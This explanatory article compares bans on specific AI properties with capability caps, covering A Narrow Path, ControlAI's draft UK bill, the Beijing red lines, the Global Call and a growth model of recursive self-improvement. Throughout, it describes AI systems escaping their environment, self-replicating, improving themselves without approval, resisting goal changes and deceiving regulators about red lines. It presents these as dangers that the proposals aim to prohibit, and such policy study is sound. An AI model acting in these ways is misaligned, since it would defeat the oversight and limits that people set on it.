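# Banning Specific Dangerous AI Properties Instead of Capping Capability

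## How does banning a property differ from capping a capability?

A property ban forbids building or running AI systems with a named feature, however capable they are otherwise. The named feature is usually self-improvement, escape from the computing environment that confines the system, or operation without human oversight. The best-known proposal is *A Narrow Path*, a plan the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. The main alternative is a capability cap, which forbids AI systems above a general level of ability, whatever their features. Supporters of both fear that people will build AI they cannot control, but they disagree about how much other AI development has to stop to prevent that.

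### Models, agents and compute

The debate is mostly about frontier models. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because someone releases a better one.

A model on its own only turns input into output, such as a question into an answer. An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run on a computer, then the software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which outputs the next action. The loop can run for hours with nobody watching. Most worries about AI escaping or acting without oversight concern agents, because a model that only answers questions cannot act on its answers.

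Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, step by step, until it predicts its training data well. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for ability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can measure ability until the model exists and is tested. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, as Rijo reports. These laws attach duties to models above the threshold, whereas a capability cap would prohibit those models.

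Training compute is a loose proxy for capability. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would impose costs on small developers, since it was about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them considerably less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress and warns that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss some strong models.

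"Most" allows exceptions, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Still, if Sacks and McCandlish are both about right, models near the frontier can differ at least tenfold in training compute. A cap written in FLOP would then restrict some of them but not others.

### The objection that rivals will build it anyway

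Whether a proposal bans a property or caps capability, critics reply that restraint is pointless. They argue that autonomous AI, meaning agents that work for long stretches without a person, promises so much commercial and military advantage that somebody will build it. If one company or country holds back, the others will carry on, and the same system will arrive a little later from a builder who may be less careful. The party that held back will have given up the advantage without making anyone safer.

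In June 2026 Anthropic urged its competitors to pursue a form of arms control for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) described this effort as possibly imperative and certainly hard to achieve. By September the heads of several rival companies were calling for restraint, but Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

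But the objection is strongest against a party that stops alone and stays stopped, which few serious proposals recommend. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for closing off the most powerful general systems, and an appendix sketches how a cap might begin. The US government would ask companies to cease new training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, open talks with other countries that host AI development, and tell them that the American pause may end if they refuse to take similar steps. The United States would therefore pause first without committing to stay paused while others moved ahead.

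The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* offers another reply to the objector. If someone admits that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI development, but rules out restraint as unworkable, the essay says their position in those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". It concludes that governments and companies should at least develop the ability to stop, in case stronger evidence of danger arrives. This is a good argument for trying, but it gives no reason to expect that a rival would agree.

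*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers what happens if a government acts on the objection and races. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI and the risk of war as high for an American national project to reach advanced AI first, and both as low for a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and they concede that a halt would be difficult to implement. If the ratings are even roughly right, the claim that rivals will build it anyway is a reason to look for a rule that rivals would sign and could see each other following.

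### Four things a rule can forbid

Aguirre's limit is a capability cap in its plainest form, a numerical one. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks governments to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. This is also a cap, because it bans a level of ability, but it sets no number and leaves open how to measure that level.

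Property bans entered mainstream politics in 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. The same month, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until it can be done safely. In RSI, AI systems make better AI systems, which in turn make better ones, with shrinking human involvement.

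A "red line" is a prohibition meant to hold without exception, and people use the term loosely for bans on properties, behaviours and uses. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, to which the computer scientist Stuart Russell contributed, separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours. A use ban forbids people to use AI for a specific purpose, while a behaviour ban forbids AI systems to take a specific action, whether or not a person asked for it. For example, an agent must not spy through webcams, even where spying would help with a legitimate request. The Forum expects authorities to enforce use bans mostly by punishing people afterwards, as with other limits on human conduct. For behaviour bans, it expects a mixture of penalties and design requirements that developers must meet before release.

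| Rule | What it forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability cap | Any system above a general level of ability | No training run above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Property ban | Any system with a named feature, however capable it is otherwise | No AI that improves itself |
| Use ban | A named purpose, whichever system serves it | No AI for mass surveillance of public spaces |
| Behaviour ban | A named action by the system, whoever asks for it | No breaking into computer systems |

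A cap and a property ban can lead to opposite decisions about the same two systems. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP might stop an enormous model that only predicts the weather but allow a much smaller one that a company uses to rewrite its model-training code. A ban on self-improvement would stop the smaller model and allow the weather model.

### Abilities, conduct and permission

Banning a property is not fully distinct from capping a capability, because two of the three usual properties are themselves capabilities. Breakout ability is a system's ability to get out of the computing environment that confines it. Self-improvement also depends on a capability, since a system can take over the work of making better AI only if it can do what AI researchers and engineers do.

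People who measure AI treat automated AI research and self-replication as capabilities. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts how well successive models perform on simplified versions of both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' policies by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the companies count automated AI research and autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running without human help, among their capability thresholds. A law against systems that can do such things is a limit on capability, but a narrower one than Aguirre's cap.

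Banning a property rather than capping capability therefore involves two distinctions, one between general ability and specific abilities, and another between what a system can do and what it does or has permission to do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sorts sources of risk along these lines into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do, including evading human oversight, self-replicating, self-improving and automating AI research. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are what its surroundings allow, and they include its access to tools and computing power and the level of human oversight. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in its account of the code that developers have to examine these other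 sources of risk as well as capabilities.

Operation without oversight, the third of the usual properties, describes how people run a system. Whether a system is supervised indicates little about its capability, since people can leave a weak system unsupervised or supervise a highly capable one.

Sources differ on whether to class an item as a capability, a behaviour or a use. Self-replication is a capability in the European code and a behaviour on the World Economic Forum's list. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, includes running critical infrastructure without human oversight among the forbidden uses. Under its proposal, behaviour bans would require that a system be unable, by design, to carry out certain actions even when instructed to, which makes them bans on an ability. A government's support for "red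 lines on self-replication" therefore doesn't by itself show whether it would ban the ability to self-replicate or only the act.

A company might own a coding model that can do much of an AI engineer's work. At first, the software executes each command the model proposes only after an engineer reads and approves it. A month later, the company turns off the approval step and lets the model work through the night. The company hasn't retrained the model, so its training compute and skill are the same as before.

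A capability cap treats a model the same whether an engineer approves every line or it runs overnight without oversight, because its general ability is the same. A ban on systems able to do AI research also treats both arrangements alike, since a model with that ability breaks the ban even under supervision. A ban on running without human oversight allows the first arrangement and forbids the second. Under a ban on the activity of automated AI research, legality depends on what the model was working on that night. It could repair the company's billing software, but not improve the code that trains the next model. Under a ban on breaking into computer systems, legality depends on which commands the model issued and whether they ran. An engineer who had to approve each command would have had a chance to refuse one that broke the ban.

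Rules about an AI system's conduct let the company keep a valuable tool, but a single changed setting can put the system in the forbidden state. Rules about its abilities give a margin of safety, because a system that cannot break out stays contained whatever its settings are. But they also remove more of the system's usefulness. For example, finding a hole in a computer's defences takes largely the same skill whether the aim is to escape through it or to close it.

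### Two claims for property bans

Supporters say that rivals will accept property bans more readily than a cap, because a government can give up one dangerous property and still keep AI's medical and industrial benefits and most of the prestige. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) reports that the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in September 2025, presents its demands as narrow prohibitions aimed at the most severe risks rather than a blanket moratorium.

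Whether that is so depends on how much of AI's value developers would lose by giving up the banned property. *Bounded AI might be viable* states that a safer kind of AI must demonstrably deliver enough value to make up for what developers forgo. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs. If that is right, a ban on self-improvement, though narrowly worded, may require whoever is ahead, or hopes to be, to give up a great deal.

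The other claim is that property bans are easier to check. Fast Company South Africa notes that policy forums, including the OECD, argue that red lines can be made verifiable. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* is more guarded and argues that this depends on the property. Self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes, so a regulator can define it fairly precisely. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because an agent that gathers extra computing power to finish a harmless task might or might not count. The essay also argues that developers probably could not prove that today's language models will stay within a given red line.

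A compute cap limits a single number, which comes from physical chips that somebody has to house and power, although laboratories usually keep their figures secret for competitive reasons. To check a ban on a property, an inspector would need either a test of the model or a record of what the model did and who was watching. At present, as AI Safety Connect complains, companies set, measure and judge their own limits.

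The two claims may also conflict. A ban on an ability lets an inspector test the model itself, but the signatory has to give up a useful system. A ban on unattended operation requires a smaller sacrifice, but a system that is supervised during an inspection could be running unattended an hour later.

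## What do A Narrow Path and similar proposals prohibit?

*A Narrow Path* combines three property bans with a capability cap. ControlAI starts from the premise that AI could cause human extinction and proposes a response meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, without one country imposing its rules on the rest. The plan has three phases. Phase 0, Safety, contains the prohibitions and the laws and regulators that countries would need to stop anyone from building superintelligence for two decades. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining those measures. Phase 2, Flourishing, covers the science that people would need to build far more powerful AI and stay in control of it.

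Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained why the plan would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. ControlAI estimated that superintelligence was three to fifteen years away. Choosing a number made ControlAI consider whether the whole package would hold for that long, instead of whether each measure would help a little. Twenty years also allows for slow governments and for planners' tendency to underestimate how long things take. Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expects AI to automate most labour at current rates even if nobody builds superintelligence.

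### The four conditions

Phase 0 depends on four conditions. When the White House asked for advice on an AI action plan, ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (March 2025) restated them as bans on AIs improving AIs, environmental breakout, unbounded AIs and superintelligent AIs.

*A Narrow Path* prohibits AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans", which it calls found systems. Developers produce found systems through mathematical optimisation, such as training a neural network, rather than by writing them line by line. Miotti says ControlAI concentrated on found systems improving other found systems because people understand them poorly and could not keep up if they improved one another at machine speed. People may still improve AI themselves, and handwritten code may optimise other handwritten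 code.

Miotti's clearest example of a violation is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop its successor, GPT-5. The ban clearly allows an AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers, and it does not cover AI that designs computer chips. Many cases lie in between, such as an OpenAI researcher using code from a language model to improve the company's systems. Miotti calls this a spectrum and would leave the edge cases to the courts.

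The 2025 wording of the breakout ban forbids a system from leaving its designated environment. It also forbids a system from reaching outside systems or networks, even with permission, if the regulator judges the extent of the access unsafe. A company could therefore break the rule by giving an agent too much access. Miotti puts the burden of proof on the company. A company that finds its model can break out must remove or constrain that ability, or give up the model if it can do neither.

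An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot state its limits in advance. Miotti says engineers can calculate how much traffic a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, but AI developers learn what a model can do only after training it, sometimes a year later. ControlAI would prohibit developing or deploying a system without a robust safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. The safety case would have to address "capabilities of concern", such as helping people make biological weapons. Miotti thinks a network that only reads cancer scans would pass easily, and so would Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, because it only predicts the structure of proteins.

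Miotti disagreed with the interviewer's suggestion that "unbounded" meant "general". He said a developer might bound a general model by guaranteeing, for example, that it had seen no chemistry in training and had not worked any out from other text. But he conceded that nobody had yet bounded a general system.

None of these rules requires a person to watch a system while it runs. ControlAI relies instead on developers showing beforehand what a system will be unable to do, which makes monitoring less important.

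Under the remaining condition, the capability cap, AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". This would prohibit a system above that level even if it never modified another AI's code, could not leave its server and had an excellent safety case. The cap is the hardest of the four conditions to measure. Miotti compares the field today to the time before thermometers, when people could feel that one thing was hotter than another but could not measure temperature. He considers compute the best available proxy for capability, though an imperfect one.

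The property bans help protect this cap. Miotti argues that an AI that can improve AIs or escape its environment can nullify any limits a government sets, just as a cell is useless if the prisoner can open the door. He therefore presents both bans as necessary parts of a larger set of limits, and doesn't claim they would be enough without the cap.

### Licences, regulators and a treaty

ControlAI proposed that a national regulator in each country enforce the conditions. For the United States, it proposed a permanent agency outside the Commerce Department, with commissioners from both parties, that would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same threshold as the European Union's. The application would have to include procedures for shutting the system down if its risks became unacceptable. Data centres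 and cloud providers running above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence stating the product's purpose and sector.

A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence would therefore apply even to data centres too slow to train a large model in a commercially useful time. This gives the regulator a margin in case a developer tries to split a training run among several smaller sites.

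The thresholds determine who needs a licence, so a company could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with the regulator's approval. The bans on dangerous capabilities would apply to models of every size. A commenter in the forum discussion of *A Narrow Path* thought the plan's primary weakness was that monitoring large data centres is a difficult way to block better algorithms. The bans partly address this because they cover dangerous small models too, but the regulator would still have to find those models.

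*A Narrow Path* would let national regulators stop a training run, revoke a licence permanently, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Regulators would need independence from politicians to use these powers freely, and critics doubt that China's political system would allow this. A treaty would commit countries to common prohibitions. In Phase 1, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would monitor stocks of computing hardware and make sure that each country had a working licensing system.

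### The dispute over found systems

When ControlAI presented the plan on the forum, one critic suspected that the ban on AIs improving AIs did not belong in a safety plan. The critic thought the ban would address few dangers that the other conditions missed, and would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The critic preferred keeping the other three conditions and putting more weight on reacting to dangers as they appeared, because that would burden developers less.

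ControlAI replied that its definition of "found systems" already reduced the burden of the ban. It said the ban applied only to AI produced by mathematical optimisation, so it affected a very small share of all AI activities and left most innocuous software alone. In response, ControlAI was asked whether the definition covered nearly all useful AI systems today. If so, the ban was still fairly onerous. ChatGPT, for example, runs on numbers that developers find with gradient descent, the standard optimisation method for neural networks.

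ControlAI was counting the activities the ban would prohibit, while its critic was counting found systems. ChatGPT is a found system, but people could still use it to plan a holiday or draft a contract. The ban applies only when one found system improves another, which most uses of AI don't involve.

But the critic was right that the ban would take something very valuable from the few organisations it affected. The definition exempts handwritten software, but AI companies were not relying on that for rapid progress. They would lose the use of their best models to build the next ones, and Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic and OpenAI already speed up their engineers in this way. The ban's strength depends on what counts as "considerable" help. If courts interpreted this loosely, companies could carry on much as before, and the critic's other complaint, that the ban would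 be too weak, would be correct.

### Four systems under the four conditions

The conditions have very different effects on a protein-structure predictor like AlphaFold, a chat assistant, a coding agent that runs training experiments, and a handwritten script that tries out settings for training a neural network and keeps the best ones.

| System | AIs improving AIs | Breakout | Unbounded AI | Cap on general intelligence |
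|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Passes, unless its output trains another model | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Chat assistant | Depends on the task | Passes if it has no tools | Fails until its developer can bound it | Depends on the measure |
| Coding agent running training experiments | Fails | Depends on its skills and access | Fails until its developer can bound it | Depends on the measure |
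| Handwritten parameter-search script | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of the prohibitions cover the script. Its purpose is to improve a found system, but a person wrote it line by line and can list every setting it will try. If an engineer adds a small neural network to predict which setting to try next, the script will contain a found system that helps improve another one. Read literally, the ban would then apply, although the danger would hardly have changed.

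The coding agent might do the same job as the script, choosing settings and comparing results, but it can also rewrite the training code and come up with new methods. ControlAI most wants to stop this kind of system. Because it can write and run its own code, its developer would struggle to predict what it could do. Its programming skill is also part of what a system would need to break out of its environment.

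The protein predictor could be dangerous even though it is bounded. If a regulator counted protein design for weapons as a capability of concern, the developer would have to show that the predictions gave no serious help with it. If a laboratory used the predictions to train a better predictor, one found system would also be improving another.

Chat assistants are the most commercially important case. An assistant does not improve any AI when it summarises a contract, but it might when it writes training code. The ban on unbounded AI is a larger problem. The developer would have to show, for example, that the assistant could not help with biological weapons, and according to Miotti, nobody had managed to bound a general system. A strict regulator could therefore take the most familiar kind of AI off the market, which is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that the plan leaves other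 AI development alone. A lenient regulator might accept test results and filters as a sufficient safety case, but this evidence would provide much less assurance than a bridge engineer's calculation. How much of the AI industry could continue under Phase 0 depends largely on which standard of evidence regulators apply.

The cap applies equally to the assistant and the coding agent if they run on the same model. Whether that model surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks" depends on which tasks the regulator chooses and which humans it compares the model with.

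### From properties to precursors

ControlAI later reorganised its prohibitions around "precursors" to superintelligence, meaning technologies and abilities that would bring it closer. Its campaign strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process and persuade them to take a position. The policies would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, along with precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. Developers of advanced AI would need a licence, and before running an AI they would have to demonstrate that it would not use forbidden capabilities. This last requirement is not quite consistent with the plan's outright ban on dangerous capabilities, because on its own it would allow a system to have a dangerous ability that it reliably left unused.

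ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the United Kingdom, is much more precise. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, supported the drafting, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Under the bill, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage British security because it is able to neutralise, get round or otherwise defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on a comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Labour MP Alex Sobel has promoted, also defines superintelligence by what it could do to national security and human oversight.

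Defining superintelligence by its effects avoids having to measure general intelligence, but it creates two other problems. Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army, so a court would have to infer that from the system's lesser abilities. A system that was extraordinarily good at hacking but poor at everything else might also meet the definition, although few people would call it superintelligent.

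The bill sorts precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. Resources are measurable inputs such as compute, which the government would monitor. The larger suppliers of computing capacity would have to record who received it, how much and, where known, for what purpose.

Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful actions, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data and not rewarding the relevant behaviour during training.

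The bill bans all work on accelerants, which are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. It names one, automated AI research. An individual who intentionally pursued it could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

The bill bans automated AI research only when the AI acts with "material autonomy". This means that the AI determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. The coding agent from the earlier example could keep running training experiments if an engineer approved its plan before each such stage. The bill is stricter than *A Narrow Path* on chips, because it counts the autonomous design of specialised AI hardware as automated AI research. Miotti said that ControlAI's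 original ban did not cover chip design.

Much of the bill's practical effect would come from its rules on skills. It makes it an offence to do work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, even for a beneficial purpose. A security firm that trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their consent, to find weaknesses could therefore be committing a crime, because a model that can do this with permission can generally do it without permission too.

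If developers of general models materially improved one of the skills, even as a side effect, a court would presume a substantial risk that their work could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove recklessness. But the draft states that gains in one ability can carry over to another, and better programming ability usually makes a model better at hacking. Although the bill sets no numerical limit on general ability, it could make general progress legally risky well before anyone approached superintelligence.

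Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), but it left room for narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

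### The Beijing statement and the Global Call

Seven months before *A Narrow Path*, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as the Beijing statement. The statement proposes five red lines. An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance. It should not act to unduly increase its own power, and it should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. It should not be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. It should also not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

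The other four rules depend on the rule against deception, because a test for self-replication reveals little if the system can hide that ability. IDAIS puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines.

The Beijing rule on self-improvement is much more permissive than ControlAI's because it allows the work if humans approve it. The rule covers systems that create new AI of similar or greater ability, such as GPT-4 building GPT-5. But OpenAI would comply if its engineers approved the work and took part in it, even if GPT-4 did a considerable share. In Miotti's example, GPT-4 doing a considerable share is itself the violation. The Beijing statement also has no cap on general intelligence. It calls for governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or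 capability thresholds, so that they know which advanced systems exist and can restrict the dangerous ones.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the call, which more than 300 prominent people have signed. The organisers endorse no specific prohibition and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They offer examples, but signing the call does not show support for any of them.

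Several of the examples concern how people use AI. Governments might forbid anyone to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, or to deploy weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others concern the systems themselves, including one that would prohibit systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. The Beijing wording is stricter because it requires human assistance as well as approval. If authorisation alone were enough, a manager could approve a project once and leave the AI to do all the work.

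Another example, the termination principle, would prohibit systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control of them. This is closer to a rule about human oversight than anything in *A Narrow Path*. An unattended agent could still comply if it had a working off switch, although someone would have to notice the loss of control in time to use it.

The campaign's example of a cyber red line would prohibit, among other things, the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can repair them. Because this rule depends on how fast defenders are, the same agent could break it one year and comply with it the next if defenders became faster.

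### Banning a combination

In *Keep the Future Human*, by contrast, Aguirre objects mainly to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The safest systems have only one of these features. A bot that bids in auctions has only autonomy, and a small language model has only generality. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was highly capable but narrow and easy to control.

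Systems with two of the features are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre says they would require major efforts to manage. He would keep the "gate" closed to systems that combine all three at a high level, which is how he describes full artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. This would allow a brilliant general assistant that only answers questions, or a superhuman protein predictor. It would prohibit a sufficiently capable general agent that pursued goals by itself, whether or not it worked on AI research.

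The scheme preserves more of AI's usefulness than a plain cap on intelligence. But a company could make a permitted assistant prohibited just by turning it into an agent. All three features also come in degrees, so a regulator would have to decide how much of each was too much. Aguirre's compute limits give the regulator numerical thresholds. Besides training compute, *Keep the Future Human* defines an inference compute rate, which measures how fast a system calculates while producing its output. This matters because a developer can often make a trained model more capable by letting it calculate more before it answers, and training compute does not include that extra calculation.

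Like ControlAI, Aguirre therefore combines rules about particular properties with a limit on general capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also does both, restricting the scale of training and dangerous AI research. The Beijing statement and the Global Call's examples don't limit general capability, and the 2026 appeals to restrict recursive self-improvement focus on that single property.

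| Proposal | AI improving AI | Escape, copying and hacking | Oversight and predictability | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Bans found systems from improving found systems | Bans breakout | Bans systems without a safety case for capabilities of concern | Bans AI above human level at general tasks |
| ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan | Bans automated AI research | Bans hacking ability | Requires proof before running that a system will not use forbidden capabilities | Bans deliberate development of superintelligence |
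| ControlAI's draft UK bill | Bans automated AI research unless a person approves each material stage | Restricts improvement in hacking ability | Restricts improvement in dangerous skills that a system can exercise independently | Bans systems able to defeat the state's authorities |
| IDAIS (Beijing statement) | Bans self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Bans self-copying without human approval and assistance, and seriously harmful autonomous cyberattacks | Bans consistent deception about the red lines | No cap, but registration above a threshold |
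| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples only) | Bans significant self-improvement without human authorisation | Bans self-replication without human authorisation and the uncontrolled release of dangerous hacking agents | Bans systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control | No cap |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Not one of the three features | Not one of the three features | Bans high autonomy in combination with high generality and intelligence | Limits compute |

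## Where does ordinary AI research end and recursive self-improvement begin?

Nearly all of these proposals restrict AI that improves AI, because their supporters fear that recursive self-improvement could raise capability faster than anyone can test it or legislate for it. But programmers have long used software to write better software, so a ban has to specify when using a research tool becomes recursive self-improvement.

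### A growth model of self-improvement

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces progress, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Let R stand for research effort. Then:

dA/dt = k · A^(1−β) · R^λ

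The left side is the speed at which A improves, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ is 1 and less than doubles it if λ is smaller. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · A^(−β) · R^λ.

If research effort R stays fixed and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort just to keep growing steadily. AI could be different because it can supply the effort itself. If R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up when λ is larger than β and slows down when it is smaller.

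For example, let β be 1 and let the first doubling of A take 12 months. Later doublings would take the following number of months:

| Research effort | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 | 24 | 192 | 6,144 |
| Grows with A, λ = 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 |
| Grows with A, λ = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Grows with A, λ = 1.2 | 12 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The tenth doubling would take 512 years with fixed effort, but with λ at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Some physical limit would stop it first, but the equation can't be used to predict when.

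A fairly small change in the ratio λ/β therefore separates a slowdown from an explosion. Researchers can estimate the ratio from past data. If growth has been steady, A^β must have grown as fast as R^λ, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, on the boundary between slowdown and explosion.

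That estimate is very uncertain. In the studies they collect, estimates of yearly progress in algorithms range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole training process. If research effort triples each year, these figures imply ratios from about 0.4 to 2.1. Research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress in algorithms implies a lower ratio.

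The table also assumes that AI's contribution to research keeps pace with A, which it may not. Cunningham and colleagues check this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. On their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, research effort must double whenever efficiency does, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by only about 9% since coding agents appeared, so effort would rise by only about half with each doubling of efficiency. The loop exists, but on this rough estimate it is too weak to sustain its own acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

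It could also speed up for a while and then stall. If training depends on two algorithms and AI improves only one of them, the other eventually accounts for nearly all the compute. Some improvements are also tightly limited. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Favaro and Clark, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Others mean progress that keeps accelerating without more people or chips. Progress at a fully automated laboratory might still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough, while progress at a laboratory that still employed people might accelerate. A ban on full automation and a ban on self-sustaining acceleration could therefore apply to different laboratories.

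### From code completion to an unaided successor

Research automation is a matter of degree, and a law could set its limit at any of several stages.

| Stage | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Finishes code that an engineer has started | Everything else |
| Delegated experiments | Writes and runs whole experiments | Choose the experiments and interpret the results |
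| Experimental judgement | Chooses experiments and draws conclusions | Choose the problem and decide what goes into the next model |
| Unaided succession | Chooses the problems, then designs and trains the next model | Nothing essential |

By mid-2026, leading laboratories were using AI for much more than code completion. In a June 2026 report calling for arms control, Anthropic disclosed that AI wrote 80% of its code. Its typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and the tasks its models could reliably finish alone were doubling in length about every four months, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts.

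An eightfold increase in code does not necessarily lead to eight times as many discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues cite much lower estimates of AI's effect on productivity, ranging from 1.4–2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to about 4 times in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model. These estimates all come from people judging their own work, so the size of the effect is hard to interpret.

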